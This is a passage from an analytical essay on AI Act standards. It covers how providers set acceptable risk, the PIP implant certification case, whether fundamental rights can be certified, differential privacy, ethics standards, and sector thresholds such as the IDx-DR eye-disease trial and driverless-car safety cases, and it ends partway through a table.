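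Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not identify who makes that judgment. The draft assigns it to the provider. Its scope states that the draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Suppose two companies sell identical mole checkers with the same fingernail problem, and both follow the procedure.

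| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Users with no app, who often ignore a dark stripe | A careful general practitioner |
| Limit for one hazard | One delayed diagnosis a year | One delayed diagnosis in ten years |
| Residual risk | 0.5 a year | 0.5 a year |
| Decision | Sell the app | Keep it off the market until it recognises nails |

Both companies have a written limit, a reason for it and management approval, and both have applied their limits correctly. An auditor who checks only the procedure has to pass both, although one has decided that the product is too dangerous to sell.

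Even the unit of the limit can change whether an app passes. If Company A's sales triple, the expected number of delayed diagnoses rises to 1.5 a year, and the unchanged app no longer meets the company's annual limit. If the company had set its limit per 100,000 users, the app would still pass.

The draft places some constraints on providers. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, which reproduces part of the text, an acceptable risk is one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". An auditor can therefore ask Company A why it thinks society would accept its limit. The provider must also take account of the state of the art, so if competing apps recognise nails automatically, Company A will find it harder to defend a question that one user in ten gets wrong. An annex covers objective evidence for the criteria, and a note recommends consultation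 to take different views into account.

As with accuracy, evidence can support a limit but not fully determine it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge systems against predefined criteria within a stable baseline. A provider of a new kind of AI system may lack both the criteria and the baseline.

The same difficulty appears in a compliance questionnaire for hiring software. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 9 into questions for providers, including how they define "acceptable residual risk" and why they consider each remaining risk acceptable. These are the right questions, and written answers would let an authority or a customer disagree with the provider, but neither could use the questionnaire to determine which answers are good enough.

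For the CV tool, the provider also has to assess risks to fundamental rights. The draft counts interference with a right as harm even if the person suffers no loss and never learns of it. A company can estimate how often this will happen, but it has no obvious way to describe the resulting harm as concretely as "one delayed diagnosis a year".

Some of this may still change. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) says the German public enquiry on prEN 18228 ended on 11 November 2026, and iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. The committee could make the criteria stricter without setting a level of risk itself, for example by requiring providers to publish their limits or to have outsiders review them.

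### The PIP breast implants

The best-known European case about the limits of auditing a manufacturer concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. PIP needed a CE mark to sell its implants in the EU, and it appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes the procedure. The notified body had to examine the design file, which described the product, and audit the quality system meant to ensure that the factory made the product as described. It then had to carry out periodic inspections. If the quality system followed the relevant harmonised standards, the notified body had to presume that the system met the legal requirements. The law also allowed it to visit without warning and test products, but these steps were not part of every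 inspection.

PIP filled its implants with a gel that did not match its certification file. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, the company used a home-made gel to save money. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, but never inspected its business records or had the implants examined. The implants had been rupturing unusually often, and the scandal broke after the French medicines agency carried out an inspection in March 2010.

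Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered that PIP was not using the approved silicone if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. One held that regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU what EU law required of a notified body.

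The CJEU ruled in February 2017 (*Judgment in Case C-219/15*) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It did have to be alert, and if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that notified bodies need some discretion, but reasoned that they could not do their job if they were free to ignore such evidence. It also held that their work is meant to protect the people who end up with the devices, but that national law determines when they have to pay compensation.

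This left open what counts as evidence. An auditor who examines few records will find few warning signs, so a duty that begins only when she finds one can give her an incentive not to look.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had done enough:

- A court in Toulon ordered the company and its French subsidiary to pay provisional compensation of €3,400 each to about 1,700 women. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this decision and, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, found that the certifier had met its obligations.
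- In October 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned the 2015 ruling. Medical Xpress (2018) quotes it as saying that vigilance is an obligation.
- In February 2021 the Aix court held TÜV Rheinland liable in another case, with more than 13,000 women. A statement by the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) describes this as the first time an appeal court had done so. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges awarded each woman €3,000. In their view, the certifier should have noticed the "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel that PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made.
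- The Paris appeal court also found the certifier partly responsible. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer objected that this contradicted the CJEU's judgment and a January 2021 ruling by the appeal court in Versailles.

In March 2023, the Cour de cassation heard the appeal against the 2021 Aix ruling. It confirmed the central point of several lower-court decisions. Le Quotidien du Médecin quotes the court's finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance.

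The case does not show that audits are useless. PIP deliberately deceived its auditors, which most companies do not do, and one scandal is not enough to estimate how often audits fail. The CJEU was also interpreting the old medical devices directive, so its ruling does not automatically determine the duties of notified bodies under the AI Act.

The case does show how a quality system can look sound while the product differs from the one in the file. Only someone who compared purchases with production figures or examined the implants could see the mismatch. An auditor of an AI provider could similarly check that the digital fingerprint of the model on a customer's server matches that of the model in the test report. She could also compare the number of test cases in the report with the number the provider paid doctors to label. These checks would also catch honest mistakes, such as installing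 the wrong version.

No notified body will make such checks on most hiring tools, so an outsider may examine the CV tool only after an authority or a customer becomes suspicious.

### What process standards are good for

A large advantage of process standards is that they work for very different systems. The providers of a mole checker, a CV tool and software that controls a power grid can all name the person who approves a release, keep records of tests, and report a death within ten days. An auditor who knows the standard can check this without inventing a new test for each product, although she needs some knowledge of the field to tell a serious risk analysis from a superficial one.

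The records are most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a patient's melanoma goes undetected because the app misread her fingernail. If the provider has kept a proper file, investigators can find out whether it knew about the hazard, what it estimated, which limit it applied and who approved the release. Without the file, they may be unable to tell a reasonable decision that turned out badly from carelessness. The person who signs the file may also be more careful knowing that investigators could read it.

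A process can also cover changes that no single product test could. A provider that updates its model every week can follow a rule for which changes need a small test and which need a full one. The draft of EN 18286 allows a provider to plan certain changes in advance, including changes to a system that keeps learning, and to document their limits.

The JRC expects providers to show by testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their measures work, though it does not expect a standard to prescribe particular measures for every system. Requiring such tests would make a process standard much stronger. An auditor of the mole checker would then ask for the document recording that the fingernail question exists, and also for proof that nine out of ten users answer it correctly.

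It is too early to say whether companies that follow EN 18286 build safer AI systems, because the standard is new and most providers' duties have not yet begun. Later data will also be hard to interpret, because careful companies may adopt the standard first and would probably have had fewer accidents anyway. A company with a good reporting process may also report more incidents than a competitor that never looks for them. A fair comparison would therefore need an independent count of failures, for example from hospitals that use products from companies that follow the standard and from companies that don't.

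## Fundamental rights and ethical values: what needs a judgment

A hospital can count the melanomas that a mole checker missed, but to count violations of a fundamental right, somebody first has to decide which incidents are violations. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists these rights, which include privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. The AI Act is meant to protect them, so the people who write its standards cannot ignore them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, warns that precise standards are hard to write for discrimination, invasion of privacy and other non-physical harms. Gornet and Maxwell go further and argue that no technical standard can certify that a system respects fundamental rights.

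### The argument against certifying rights

Their argument has three premises:

1. Whether a system violates someone's rights depends on the context, and courts have to decide.
2. A harmonised standard needs thresholds, because following it is supposed to show that a system complies with the law.
3. A threshold for a right would fix a tolerated level of violation, and no such level is universal or legally acceptable.

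The premise about courts is sound, but courts also have the last word on safety. A fire door protects the right to life, and a judge can still find a door with an approved rating inadequate for a particular building. Gornet accepts this in her thesis, but replies that judges do not see a fire standard as interference in their work, whereas they might see a standard on rights that way. The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung, whom she cites, offer a better explanation. They hold that people can observe and measure safety risks, while rights are "political constructs". Two inspectors can both observe that a door burned through after 20 minutes, but they may disagree about whether anything went wrong in a shortlist of applicants.

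The premise about thresholds is too broad, because a standard needs a threshold only if passing is meant to show something about the product itself. EN 18286 became a harmonised standard without setting a performance limit for any AI system; it requires providers to set their own. But it also supports Gornet and Maxwell's conclusion, because following EN 18286 does not show that a product respects anyone's rights.

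The premise about tolerated violations equates a limit on a measurement with a limit on violations. Suppose a standard required CV-screening tools to select women at least 0.8 times as often as men. A tool with a ratio of 0.9 would pass, but a rejected woman could still sue the employer and win if the employer could not justify the remaining gap, because the presumption of conformity would cover requirements of the AI Act, not equality law. Such a threshold could therefore work as a minimum, requiring correction of tools that fail without ruling out discrimination by those that pass. In practice, people may forget that a tool that passed can still discriminate. A provider could advertise the pass, and Gornet and Maxwell expect the public to misread a CE mark as proof that a system respects rights.

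Gornet also objects that a fixed limit requires only a good enough result. Lawyers generally hold that people should protect a right as far as possible by choosing the workable option that restricts it least. She calls a fixed limit a "filter" threshold and contrasts it with an "Olympic" threshold, which demands the best result that current technology allows. An Olympic threshold is closer to the legal idea, but the committee would have to revise it whenever the technology improved. It would also excuse a provider that used the best available methods and still sold a system that discriminates.

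### A police face-recognition search

Most rights are not absolute. The police interfere with privacy whenever they search a house, but they violate the right to privacy only if they cannot justify the interference. To be justified, the interference must have a basis in law and pass the proportionality test, which European courts usually divide into four steps: legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance.

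Suppose a camera films a street robbery and the police have a still image of the robber's face. They want to compare it with a database of a million photographs of people whom they have arrested in the past. They could instead search only the 50,000 photographs of people with a conviction for robbery. The software makes 30 false matches per million comparisons, the rate NIST uses to compare systems. If the robber's photograph is there, it finds him 80% of the time. Half of all robbers are in the full database and 30% are in the smaller one. (All the figures except NIST's are invented.)

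| | Full database | People convicted of robbery |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs searched | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Innocent people on the list of matches, on average | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance that the robber is on the list | 40% | 24% |

**Legitimate aim.** No measurement is needed to establish that solving a robbery is a legitimate aim. An auditor can use the software's log to check whether every search belongs to a real investigation, which would expose an officer who looked up a neighbour.

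**Suitability.** A judge asks whether the search can contribute to the aim. Measurement helps most at this step. A 40% chance of success is probably enough, since the police do not have to show that a method always works. If tests on blurred camera images had found a 1% chance, the judge might well decide otherwise. The tests would have to use images like the one the police have.

**Necessity.** The judge then asks whether a milder measure would work as well. The smaller search exposes far fewer people but finds fewer robbers. A tester can measure the difference between 40% and 24%, but the judge has to decide whether 24% is close enough. She may also have to compare the search with ordinary police work, such as questioning everyone on the street. Scanning a million faces in a second intrudes on privacy in a different way from asking twenty people about their neighbours, and no single unit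 measures both.

**Balance.** Finally, the judge weighs the benefit against the harm. Over 100 robberies, the full search would put 16 more robbers on the lists than the smaller one, along with 2,850 more innocent people. Most of these people might never find out, but some could face questioning or a wrongful arrest, and they might come disproportionately from one ethnic group. These numbers clarify the choice but don't settle it, because a judge could allow the full search after a murder and refuse it after a bicycle theft, even with the same software and error rates.

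A face recognition search can violate a person's rights even when it makes no errors. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Moscow police had apparently used face recognition to find a man who had staged a peaceful one-person protest on the metro. Although they found the right man, the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression.

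A standard could still improve such decisions by prescribing how to measure false matches, missed matches and differences between groups. The judge would then have reliable figures for assessing suitability and necessity, and for the final balancing.

### Differential privacy

Privacy is a harder test for Gornet and Maxwell's argument, because one part of it has an exact definition and allows proofs. Differential privacy is a property of a procedure that turns personal data into an output, such as a statistic or a trained model. It limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output. A procedure M has this property at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

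P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. One person's data can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and at most about 22,000 times as likely when ε = 10.

Randomised response, a survey method, shows how such a proof works. Suppose an employer asks 1,000 employees whether they have ever had a mental illness. An app privately gives each employee a random instruction, with a 73.1% chance of telling them to answer truthfully and a 26.9% chance of telling them to give the opposite answer. Someone who has had a mental illness then says "yes" with a probability of 73.1%, and someone who has not says "yes" with a probability of 26.9%. The larger probability is 2.7 times the smaller, and the ratio is the same for "no", so ε = 1. An assessor can check this proof in a minute, but she must also check that the app produces random instructions with these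 probabilities.

The employer does not know who told the truth, but it knows how often people did, so it can estimate the share of employees who have been ill. The table assumes that the true share is 10%. The last column is for a manager who, before hearing one employee's answer, thought there was a 10% chance that this employee had been ill.

| ε | Factor e^ε | Truthful answers | Margin of error for the share (95%) | Manager's estimate after a "yes" |
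|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | ±62 points | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | ±6 points | 23% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | ±2 points | 99.96% |

With ε = 0.1, the manager and everyone else learn almost nothing. With ε = 10, the survey is accurate, but the manager can be practically certain. The proof is equally valid in all three rows, so a provider that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε tells its customers very little.

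No theorem determines the right ε, so somebody has to weigh a more accurate estimate against the risk to employees if their manager learns about their illness. If the employer only wants to know roughly how much counselling to offer, a margin of six points may be good enough. After data users found earlier test versions too inaccurate, the US Census Bureau set ε at 17.14 for the 2020 census population figures that states use to draw voting districts. It used a slightly weaker version of the guarantee, and the corresponding factor is about 28 million. This is a worst case. The actual protection may be far better, but the proof does not guarantee that.

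An assessor also has to know what the provider counts as one person's data and how often it uses that data. If the employer repeats the survey ten times, with ε = 1 each time, the total can reach ε = 10. A certificate for each survey would be correct, but an employee who answered all ten would have much less protection than any one certificate suggests.

A standard could set a maximum ε for a particular use. This would limit one kind of risk, much as a fire rating does, rather than set a tolerated number of privacy violations. Gornet and Maxwell's premise about tolerated violations therefore leaves room for thresholds on some parts of a right. But Gornet's point about filter thresholds still applies. If the maximum were 4, a provider that chose 3.9 would pass, even if 1 would have given equally useful results. A judge applying the necessity step would ask why the provider had not chosen 1.

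The right to privacy also covers much more than differential privacy does. A CV-screening tool with a very small ε could reveal almost nothing about the people whose CVs its developers used for training, but still infer from a two-year gap in a new applicant's CV that she has been ill. Differential privacy also does not address whether the employer should ask about mental illness, and a court could find a survey that asks about it unlawful at any ε.

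The French data protection authority already treats a privacy standard as partial evidence. It considers ISO/IEC 27701, a standard on managing personal data, the state of the art and encourages organisations to adopt it, but does not accept it as certification under the EU's data protection law (Ho-Dac, 2023, *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*).

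### Ethical disclosure by default

A standard that cannot decide what is acceptable can still require providers to supply the evidence for the decision. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) proposes this for "hard normative questions", which require choosing one interpretation of a value such as fairness or a trade-off between people's interests. Standards bodies could answer these questions themselves, but they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They could also copy the agreement already found in laws and treaties. ISO has mostly done this, but where there is no agreement, its documents are vague and companies make the choice.

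Under ethical disclosure by default, a standard would instead prescribe a minimum set of tests and documents for every provider. The set could include bias tests, several fairness metrics, explanations of the model, descriptions of the training data, impact assessments and records of the provider's own ethical decisions. The organisations that use a system, the people it affects, civil society groups, lawyers, courts and regulators could request this material and would then decide what is acceptable in their own case. The proposal goes beyond the AI Act, which does not give all these groups such access.

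Before agreeing to the purchase of the CV tool, a works council could see how often the tool rejects people with career breaks. A rejected applicant's lawyer could obtain the error rates for women without a long court fight. The provider could not publish only the metric that makes its tool look best. Judges would receive the same kind of evidence in every case but remain free to interpret it. This suits EU equality law, where courts rarely use fixed numerical limits.

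Gornet doubts that disclosure is enough. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, and New York's bias audits show that a company can publish a poor result without having to fix the problem. She also reports that large companies like open-ended standards because they can often comply by documenting what they already do.

Laux and colleagues raise a related worry that, under vague standards, the people who use an AI system will be blamed for its faults, although they had little influence on its design. Their own proposal does not entirely avoid this problem. A small hospital that receives 200 pages of test results can refuse to buy the tool, but it cannot redesign it, and it might not employ anyone who can interpret the results. The standards body would still have to choose which tests are compulsory. That choice matters less than setting a limit, because a court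 can order an important test that the standard omits.

Disclosure is therefore likely to work best when the recipient has expertise and power, as a regulator, court or large public buyer does. An applicant will not request disclosure if she does not know that software rejected her.

### Assessing the impact on rights

Ho-Dac, a law professor who volunteers as an expert for the French standards body, wants standards to address rights more directly. She agrees with Gornet and Maxwell that the law must decide which infringements are acceptable. But providers have to assess risks to rights before they sell a system, and most of their engineers have never studied the subject. Courts usually rule on one case at a time, after the harm has occurred. A standard could help engineers earlier by explaining which rights a type of system may affect, what those rights mean and when the law allows limits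 on them.

Ho-Dac, like Gornet and Maxwell, accepts that a standard can describe how to assess the impact on rights. Gornet and Maxwell mainly fear that the public will take a certificate for a guarantee. Ho-Dac's argument addresses the opposite danger, that engineers will leave rights to the lawyers. Gornet's research suggests that this danger is real, since some people in standards bodies consider ethics too intangible to standardise or think that rights are not their concern.

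Ho-Dac proposes a separate standard on fundamental rights impact assessments. Such assessments already exist. In 2022, for example, the Dutch government published a method for mapping the risks that an algorithm poses to human rights. Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to check people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital would therefore have to carry one out before using the CV tool, but a software company using the same tool for its own hiring normally would not.

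The hospital would have to describe:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the tool;
- which groups of people the tool may affect, and what harm it could do them;
- who will oversee the tool;
- what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

Because the hospital assesses its own use, it can consider circumstances that the provider does not know about, such as a shortage of nurses or many applicants with foreign qualifications. This partly answers the objection that rights depend on context. An auditor can check that the assessment covers every point and ask nurses whether anyone consulted them, but she cannot verify that the hospital struck the right balance. In the robbery example, the police could write an excellent assessment, with all the figures in the table, and still choose a search that a court would forbid.

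Article 27 requires the hospital to notify the authority of the results, but not to wait for its approval. JTC 21 has planned a technical report that could make rights impact assessments more consistent. But technical reports only provide information, so a hospital could not fail an audit for ignoring it.

Some researchers would change who makes the decisions. The Weizenbaum Institute in Germany argues that the AI Act weakens democratic oversight and the protection of rights by relying too heavily on private bodies for standards and conformity assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute expects neither the Act nor its standards to answer the legal and political questions that the requirements raise, and suggests that the EU consider new institutions to answer them. Ho-Dac would involve members of the European Parliament in drafting standards that affect rights. This would give the drafting committee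 more legitimacy, but members writing a general standard still could not foresee every case that a judge will face.

### Standards on ethics

Ethical questions are even harder to settle because no court can make a final ruling on them. Standards bodies have nevertheless written documents on ethics. The best known, IEEE 7000 (2021), is a process standard for addressing ethical concerns while designing a system. Developers find out whom the system will affect and what those people value, then turn those values into requirements.

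Suppose people who have cared for a relative tell the provider of the CV tool that they want a fair chance when they return to work. The provider then requires that a career break must not lower an applicant's score. This turns a vague value into something an assessor can verify, because an engineer can insert a two-year break into 200 CVs and check that every score stays the same. But recruiters may object that recent experience matters in some jobs, and the provider has to decide whose view to follow. The assessor can confirm that the provider consulted both groups and recorded its reasons, but not that its decision was right.

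JTC 21's standard EN 18274 covers the competence of professional AI ethicists. An examiner can test whether an ethicist knows the law and the main ethical theories and can follow an argument. Two ethicists who pass the same examination may still disagree about career breaks. The employer can also overrule both unless it has given them some authority over the product.

Some critics think that using standards to assess ethics misunderstands what ethics is. Gornet cites the French researcher Catherine Tessier, who holds that "ethical" can describe a question, a reflection or a deliberation, which makes "ethical conformity" a dubious idea. Other critics cited by Gornet fear that people will reduce ethics to a set of tools and stop reasoning about what they are doing. If a developer answers "yes" to "Have you considered vulnerable groups?", the answer doesn't show how much thought the developer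 gave them.

VDE has a framework that assigns indicators to values such as privacy, fairness and transparency and can produce a score for trust in the system. If that score is an average, excellent documentation can offset poor treatment of applicants. A certificate can also remain in place after the system's use has changed. An employer might buy a tool with an ethics certificate for hiring and later use the same software to decide whom to dismiss, which raises very different ethical questions.

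These are good reasons not to treat a completed checklist as a verdict. They are weaker reasons to abandon checklists, because some developers may think about carers only if a checklist mentions them. A standard could make box-ticking harder by requiring the provider to record who objected to a decision, what they said and why the provider went ahead. An outsider could then challenge the provider's reasoning, which a ticked box doesn't record.

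### Values that differ between countries

International standards bodies have to find wording that countries with different values can accept. Laux and colleagues describe the case of ISO 26000, a 2010 standard on social responsibility. ISO first considered a standard that companies could be certified against. An advisory group that included businesses, trade unions, consumer groups and developing countries recommended guidance instead. The group said ISO had no authority to set social obligations, which were a matter for governments and intergovernmental organisations. ISO followed this advice and now calls any offer of certification to ISO 26000 a misrepresentation.

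Even the guidance caused a dispute over the draft's mention of the precautionary principle, under which people should act against a serious danger before there is scientific proof of it. Governments disagreed about whether precautions had to be cost-effective. Some also feared that others could treat their experts' acceptance of a wording as evidence of state practice, which can help create binding international law. The experts were formally independent but began to defend their governments' positions. The final text largely kept to principles that states had already accepted.

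ISO and the IEC have been similarly cautious about AI. Their overview of trustworthiness, ISO/IEC TR 24028, acknowledges that people with different moral worldviews may disagree about what trustworthy AI is. It names Western ethics, Buddhism, Ubuntu and Shinto without choosing between them. ISO/IEC TR 24368, on ethical and societal concerns, does not advocate any set of values either. This restraint makes international agreement possible, but a provider cannot learn from these reports whether its CV tool may penalise career breaks.

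Measurements can also carry one country's values into another. Gornet cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who says developers designed most tests for AI bias with US law in mind, so they often fall short of European equality law. If a European committee adopted an international standard built around the US four-fifths rule, providers could run the test correctly and still miss what a European judge would look for.

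JTC 21 has an advantage over ISO here because most of its member countries belong to the EU and share the Charter, but a shared text does not remove every disagreement. The experts who wrote the EU's ethics guidelines tried but failed to agree on "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should allow, so the guidelines list "critical concerns" instead.

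## Standards for one sector: when a threshold can be set

A committee that cannot agree on limits for every kind of AI may still agree on a limit for a single task, such as finding eye disease in photographs. Gornet therefore proposes that standards bodies concentrate on sector standards. Most EU product safety laws already work this way, with separate standards for products such as toys and medical devices. The AI Act, however, sets the same requirements for software that marks exams and software that controls a power grid.

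Gornet argues that a standard needs a context to be precise. The F-score may be enough for software that sorts pictures into two groups, but it can't show whether a text summary is good. Fairness between men and women matters a lot in recruitment, while in a factory "fairness" may only mean that the software recognises two kinds of machine part equally well. A committee that writes for one sector can choose the metric and decide which requirement comes first when two conflict. Gornet also expects narrower standards to attract small companies and specialists in the field, who would counterbalance large companies.

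The EU's ecodesign law is a precedent for combining a general law with narrow rules. It covers many kinds of products, but the Commission sets the concrete requirements separately for dishwashers, ovens and fans.

In March 2025, when she last updated her thesis, Gornet advised JTC 21 to finish its general standards as a foundation but not to seek legal effect for them. She thought a vague standard with a presumption of conformity would create more loopholes than it closed. Under her proposal, providers would have had no presumption of conformity until sector standards arrived, which she admits would hurt small companies most. The Commission has since done the opposite by citing EN 18286, which applies to every sector.

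### General methods, sector limits

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a February 2026 white paper, proposes giving legal weight to two layers of standards. General standards would set duties, types of test and the form of the evidence. Sector "profiles" would add the operating conditions, metrics and acceptance thresholds. For example, a general standard might describe how to test whether a system copes with unfamiliar inputs. A profile for hospitals could then require a minimum recall and specificity for a stated range of disease rates, and a profile for railways could use the same test with different limits. Because the sectors would share tests, laboratories would need only one set of methods and tools.

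The white paper also proposes that laboratories repeat a test by reproducing the measured property rather than the exact outputs, because many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. Laboratories would first fix the software versions and the random numbers to get a baseline. Then they would vary the conditions in a controlled way, for instance by using other hardware, and report how much the result changed.

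Suppose a profile for mole checkers required a recall of at least 90%, and five laboratories measured 89.4%, 90.2%, 90.6%, 91.0% and 91.3%. If the standard allows a spread of two percentage points, the test is reproducible. But the average is 90.5% and the lowest result is below 90%, so the profile would have to specify which figure decides whether the product passes. Somebody would also have to justify the allowed spread.

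Under the proposed scheme, as the paper acknowledges, an authority for hospitals and one for digital technology could each assume that the other was checking something. Nobody has yet tried the scheme across the AI Act, but parts of medicine and driving already have something like the second layer, so they show what it takes to set a limit and test against it.

### A trial of software for diabetic eye disease

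Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR, software used in ordinary doctors' offices, examines photographs of the retina and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. No doctor checks the photographs before the patient gets the result.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR at ten doctors' surgeries in the United States. The company that made IDx-DR paid for the trial and discussed the targets beforehand with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Several precautions made the result more credible. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the company from accessing the software or the results. The staff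 who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Three experts at a separate centre determined the correct answers from better pictures, taken by professional photographers with another camera.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of eye disease. The researchers could analyse 819 of them, and 198 of those had more than mild disease.

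| | Recall (sensitivity) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Target discussed with the FDA | 85% | 82.5% |
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

The software beat both targets, but the trial did not prove that its recall is above 85%, because the confidence interval around the measured 87.2% starts at 81.8%. To pass the formal test, the company only had to rule out a recall below 75%. If the software kept scoring 87.2%, a trial would need about 890 people with the disease, instead of 198, to rule out a recall below 85%. The targets also partly reflected how many participants the researchers expected to find. A reader who sees only "87.2%, target 85%" will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

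Forty people in the trial had no complete expert reading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its recall would have been 80.7%, still above the level the trial had to rule out. Another 33 people got no result because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease.

An almost identical version had reached a recall of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to correct answers based on better pictures, less experienced photographers and a more realistic mix of patients. They also cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of such cases. So 85% was an ambitious target compared with human performance, although a different regulator could have asked for 80% or 90%.

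### After the trial

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 and created a new class of device for it (*De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*). BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that later products of the same type could use it as their reference. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists systems from three companies, including the maker of IDx-DR, that the agency has found "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device. One competitor published its evidence in August 2026. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with more than 1,200 patients, which looked for the same stage of disease as the 2018 trial. The FDA's decision about one product had given the whole field a common task without a committee writing a standard.

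The company later paired an improved version of the product with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye and captures less of the retina. Because of these changes, the company ran another trial at eight surgeries in 2023, again with the FDA's advice on the targets, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

Evidence from everyday use is more about access than accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the maker reports more than 1,000 clinics have the system. Unusually, the maker also takes on liability by contract. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which this kind of software raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. This is an important benefit, but a clinic that wants to know whether recall is still 87% would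 have to send a sample of its own patients to specialists, including patients the software has cleared.

### Why road tests are not enough

For cars, the hardest harm to test for is death, because it is so rare. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their rate is no worse. The formula is the one for a faultless accuracy test, with miles in place of photographs:

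n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one person died during the test, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars.

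Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. A company can drive that far before it sells anything, but it cannot drive the much longer distance needed to do the same for deaths.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given place, with evidence for each step. Two standards use safety cases for driverless cars. UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle and its operation. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers the AI components of road vehicles. It builds on two older car standards, one about faulty electronics and one about hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera that can't see a pedestrian against a low sun.

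The developer starts with a main claim, for example that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe when driven on the streets of one city, at up to 50 km/h and never in snow. The developer then divides this claim into smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi notices pedestrians in time | Staged crossings, simulations, recordings from the road | People who cross in ways the testers did not try |
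| It does not drive in snow | Forecasts, a snow detector, a rule for pulling over | Snow that starts in the middle of a tunnel |
| It stops safely if a computer fails | Engineers switch off parts on purpose | Two computers that fail for the same reason |

This structure lets the developer replace some of the 275 million miles with evidence about more frequent events. Suppose that every death happened because the taxi noticed a pedestrian too late, and that one in 500 such failures killed somebody. About 550,000 miles without such a failure would then support the same claim as 275 million miles without a death. But this depends on the figure of 500, and if that figure comes from human drivers, it may be wrong for a car that makes different mistakes.

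UL 4600 lists many hazards and common reasoning errors that the developer must consider, and it requires an independent assessment. The developer must also keep checking its claims after release. If the taxi reacts late more often than the developer assumed, the argument fails even if nobody has been hurt. An assessor can still overlook a missing hazard, as with a risk management file.

Neither standard sets a maximum crash rate, so the developer, or an authority that licenses the cars, has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. This is a problem for the idea that general standards should describe methods and leave the thresholds to sector standards, because even in a single sector the committees mostly described a method.

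### What driverless cars have shown since

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of 2025. It had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Human drivers would have had about 38 over the same distance on similar streets, so Waymo's rate was 92% lower. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with so few crashes. At 95% confidence, Waymo's true rate is below 0.05 such crashes per million miles, compared with 0.22 for human drivers.

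The size of the advantage depends heavily on the comparison. The table shows crashes with any reported injury, per million miles.

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
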